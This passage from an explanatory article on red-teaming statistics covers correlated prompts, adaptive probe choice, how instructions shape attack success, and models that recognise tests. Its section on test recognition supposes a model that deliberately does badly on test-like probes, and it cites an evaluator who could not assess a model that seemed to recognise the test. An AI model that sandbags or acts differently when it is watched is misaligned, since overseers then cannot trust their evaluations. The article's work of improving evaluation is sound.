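A team can estimate the correlation from its own results and widen its confidence intervals accordingly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to do this with clustered standard errors, which count a group with perfectly correlated scores as one observation. But this method is unreliable with only 20 templates. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal 5 percent error rate has an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent.

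Asking the same grader again has limited value for a similar reason. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments by one language model. If their correlation is 0.5, ten judgments are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never make them worth more than two. The paper estimates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses, because pooling them would make even a good grader's judgments look highly correlated. A red team that wants to know how its grader's errors cluster should likewise use responses it knows are failures.

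### How following up a win breaks the proof

The order in which a team chooses its probes can invalidate the filter even if each pair is a fair coin flip when the team runs it. Suppose the model lacks the capability, and the team writes another probe of the same kind whenever a probe wins but switches to a stranger kind, whose scores vary more, whenever a control wins. For simplicity, assume that all pairs of one kind have the same margin and that each new kind has a larger margin than the last.

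Someone who sees only the margins can now work out most of the signs. Suppose the first four margins are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The second margin equals the first, so the team stayed with the same kind, which means the first probe won. The third and fourth margins are each larger than the one before, so the second and third probes lost. This violates the proof's assumption that the signs are fair coin flips even for an observer who knows all the margins.

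This way of choosing probes also pushes losses down the ranking. Each loss ends a kind, and every later kind has larger margins, so the pairs with the largest margins are all wins until the next loss. If the team stops as soon as the filter allows a report, it needs only ten wins in a row. The chance of this is about 9 percent in 200 coin flips, but 39 percent in 1,000, far above the target of 10 percent. If the team had fixed a list of 1,000 null pairs with distinct margins in advance, the chance of a false report would have been about 0.1 percent.

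Some kinds of adaptive choice are safe. *AdaPT* (Lei and Fithian, 2016) lets an analyst revise the threshold for each hypothesis, even on a hunch, as long as the procedure hides part of the information in the p-values from the analyst. *Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking* (Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman, 2020) uses the same idea to control the familywise error rate.

A red team could adapt this idea to its choice of probes. One person would run and grade the pairs, and tell the person writing the probes only how large each difference was, not which prompt scored higher. The writer could then follow up large differences. The sizes of later differences would depend on the sizes of earlier ones but not on their signs, so the signs of fair null pairs would stay independent. But the writer couldn't read the responses and would sometimes follow up a pair in which the control scored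 higher. A betting account permits ordinary follow-ups, but it needs a reliable bound on the false-success rate.

### How instructions shape a whole set of prompts

Prompts by different authors may still resemble one another if the authors worked from the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, such as length and whether they defined harm. It then tested how some of these differences affect results. All the attackers in that experiment were language models, so it is only indirect evidence about human red teams.

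The researchers took five sets of instructions that real organizations had written for people and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts for each version and refined them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, which another language model graded.

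| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Low / medium / high detail about the harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

A typical change in the kind of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a change of target model, which shifted them by 1.31. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a leading proprietary model as the attacker or the target.

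The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than 20,812 results might suggest. Every version of a source text kept the same examples and definitions, so these comparisons rest on five texts. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the texts may explain part of the effect.

Still, the results are a reason not to pool prompts as though they were all independent. If 1,000 prompts share one set of instructions and have a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 10.99 and the effective sample size is about 91. If ten teams with unrelated instructions write 100 prompts each, with the same correlation within each team, the design effect is 1.99 and the effective sample size is about 503. The gain may be much smaller if all ten teams use the same instructions.

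Probes should also come from the same instructions as their controls or the pool of null prompts. Otherwise the difference in instructions alone could make one group score higher.

### When probes look like tests

A model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. If the probes are obviously artificial and the controls look like ordinary requests, their scores may differ even if the model lacks the capability. Because this difference in appearance runs through the whole campaign, it can shift many pairs in the same direction.

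Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 records of conversations and software tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked about where each record came from. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored 76 to 89 percent, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

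These figures measure what models can recognize when asked, not what they notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all represent tests and real use differently in some internal layers. This difference need not affect their responses.

Studies have found different effects on a model's behavior when it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's recognition of tests changed its behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one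 outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

If a model deliberately does badly on probes that look like tests, the controls will win more often and the team may miss a real capability. If an incapable model is more willing to attempt a task that looks like a harmless exercise, it may give long, confident, wrong answers instead of refusing. A lenient grader will pass some of these answers, and the team may report a capability that doesn't exist.

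Matching the wording of a probe and its control may not be enough when the conversation has several turns. Li and colleagues had models rate how test-like records of real use seemed, and found that 11 percent of the variation in the ratings came from which model had produced the record. All the judging models rated Claude Opus 4.5's records as the most like real use. A control that contains a reference model's earlier replies may therefore seem more or less like a test than a probe that contains the tested model's own replies. A team can ask several models to rate how test-like its probes and controls seem, then rewrite the pairs whose ratings differ. This takes extra runs and can't rule out differences that don't show up in the ratings.

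### What the remedies cost

Using one probe per template removes the correlation that templates cause, but 200 probes then require 200 templates instead of 20. The team also no longer learns how well each template works with different tasks. The probes may still share an author and a grader.

Fixing the list in advance prevents earlier results from influencing later probes. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register the kinds of harm, the sampling plan and the decision rule before they decide whether to release a model. However, a fixed list may miss weaknesses that follow-ups would find. In *CART*, for example, the automated program did better than a replay of fixed prompts. A team can reduce this problem by exploring freely first, then freezing a list of new probes and controls and using only their results in the filter, though it has to do the work of both stages.

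Independent teams reduce the influence of one author's habits, but they cost more and may duplicate one another's work. They need separate instructions and should not share results until they have finished. If they all use the same grader, its flaws can produce the same false success in every team's results. Because an adaptive campaign counts as one trial in Kaur's analysis, a few teams provide only a few trials, no matter how many prompts each team writes.

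Keeping a log of every prompt takes less work. The log should include abandoned drafts and failures, and record each prompt's author, template and number of runs, as well as any earlier result that inspired it. Logging doesn't make the prompts independent, but it lets other people group related prompts and recalculate the evidence without guessing. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none with enough information to judge the correlation.

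Publishing the full log could help attackers, so a team may have to show it only to a trusted auditor. For instructions too sensitive to publish, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing their main features, such as length and whether they included examples.
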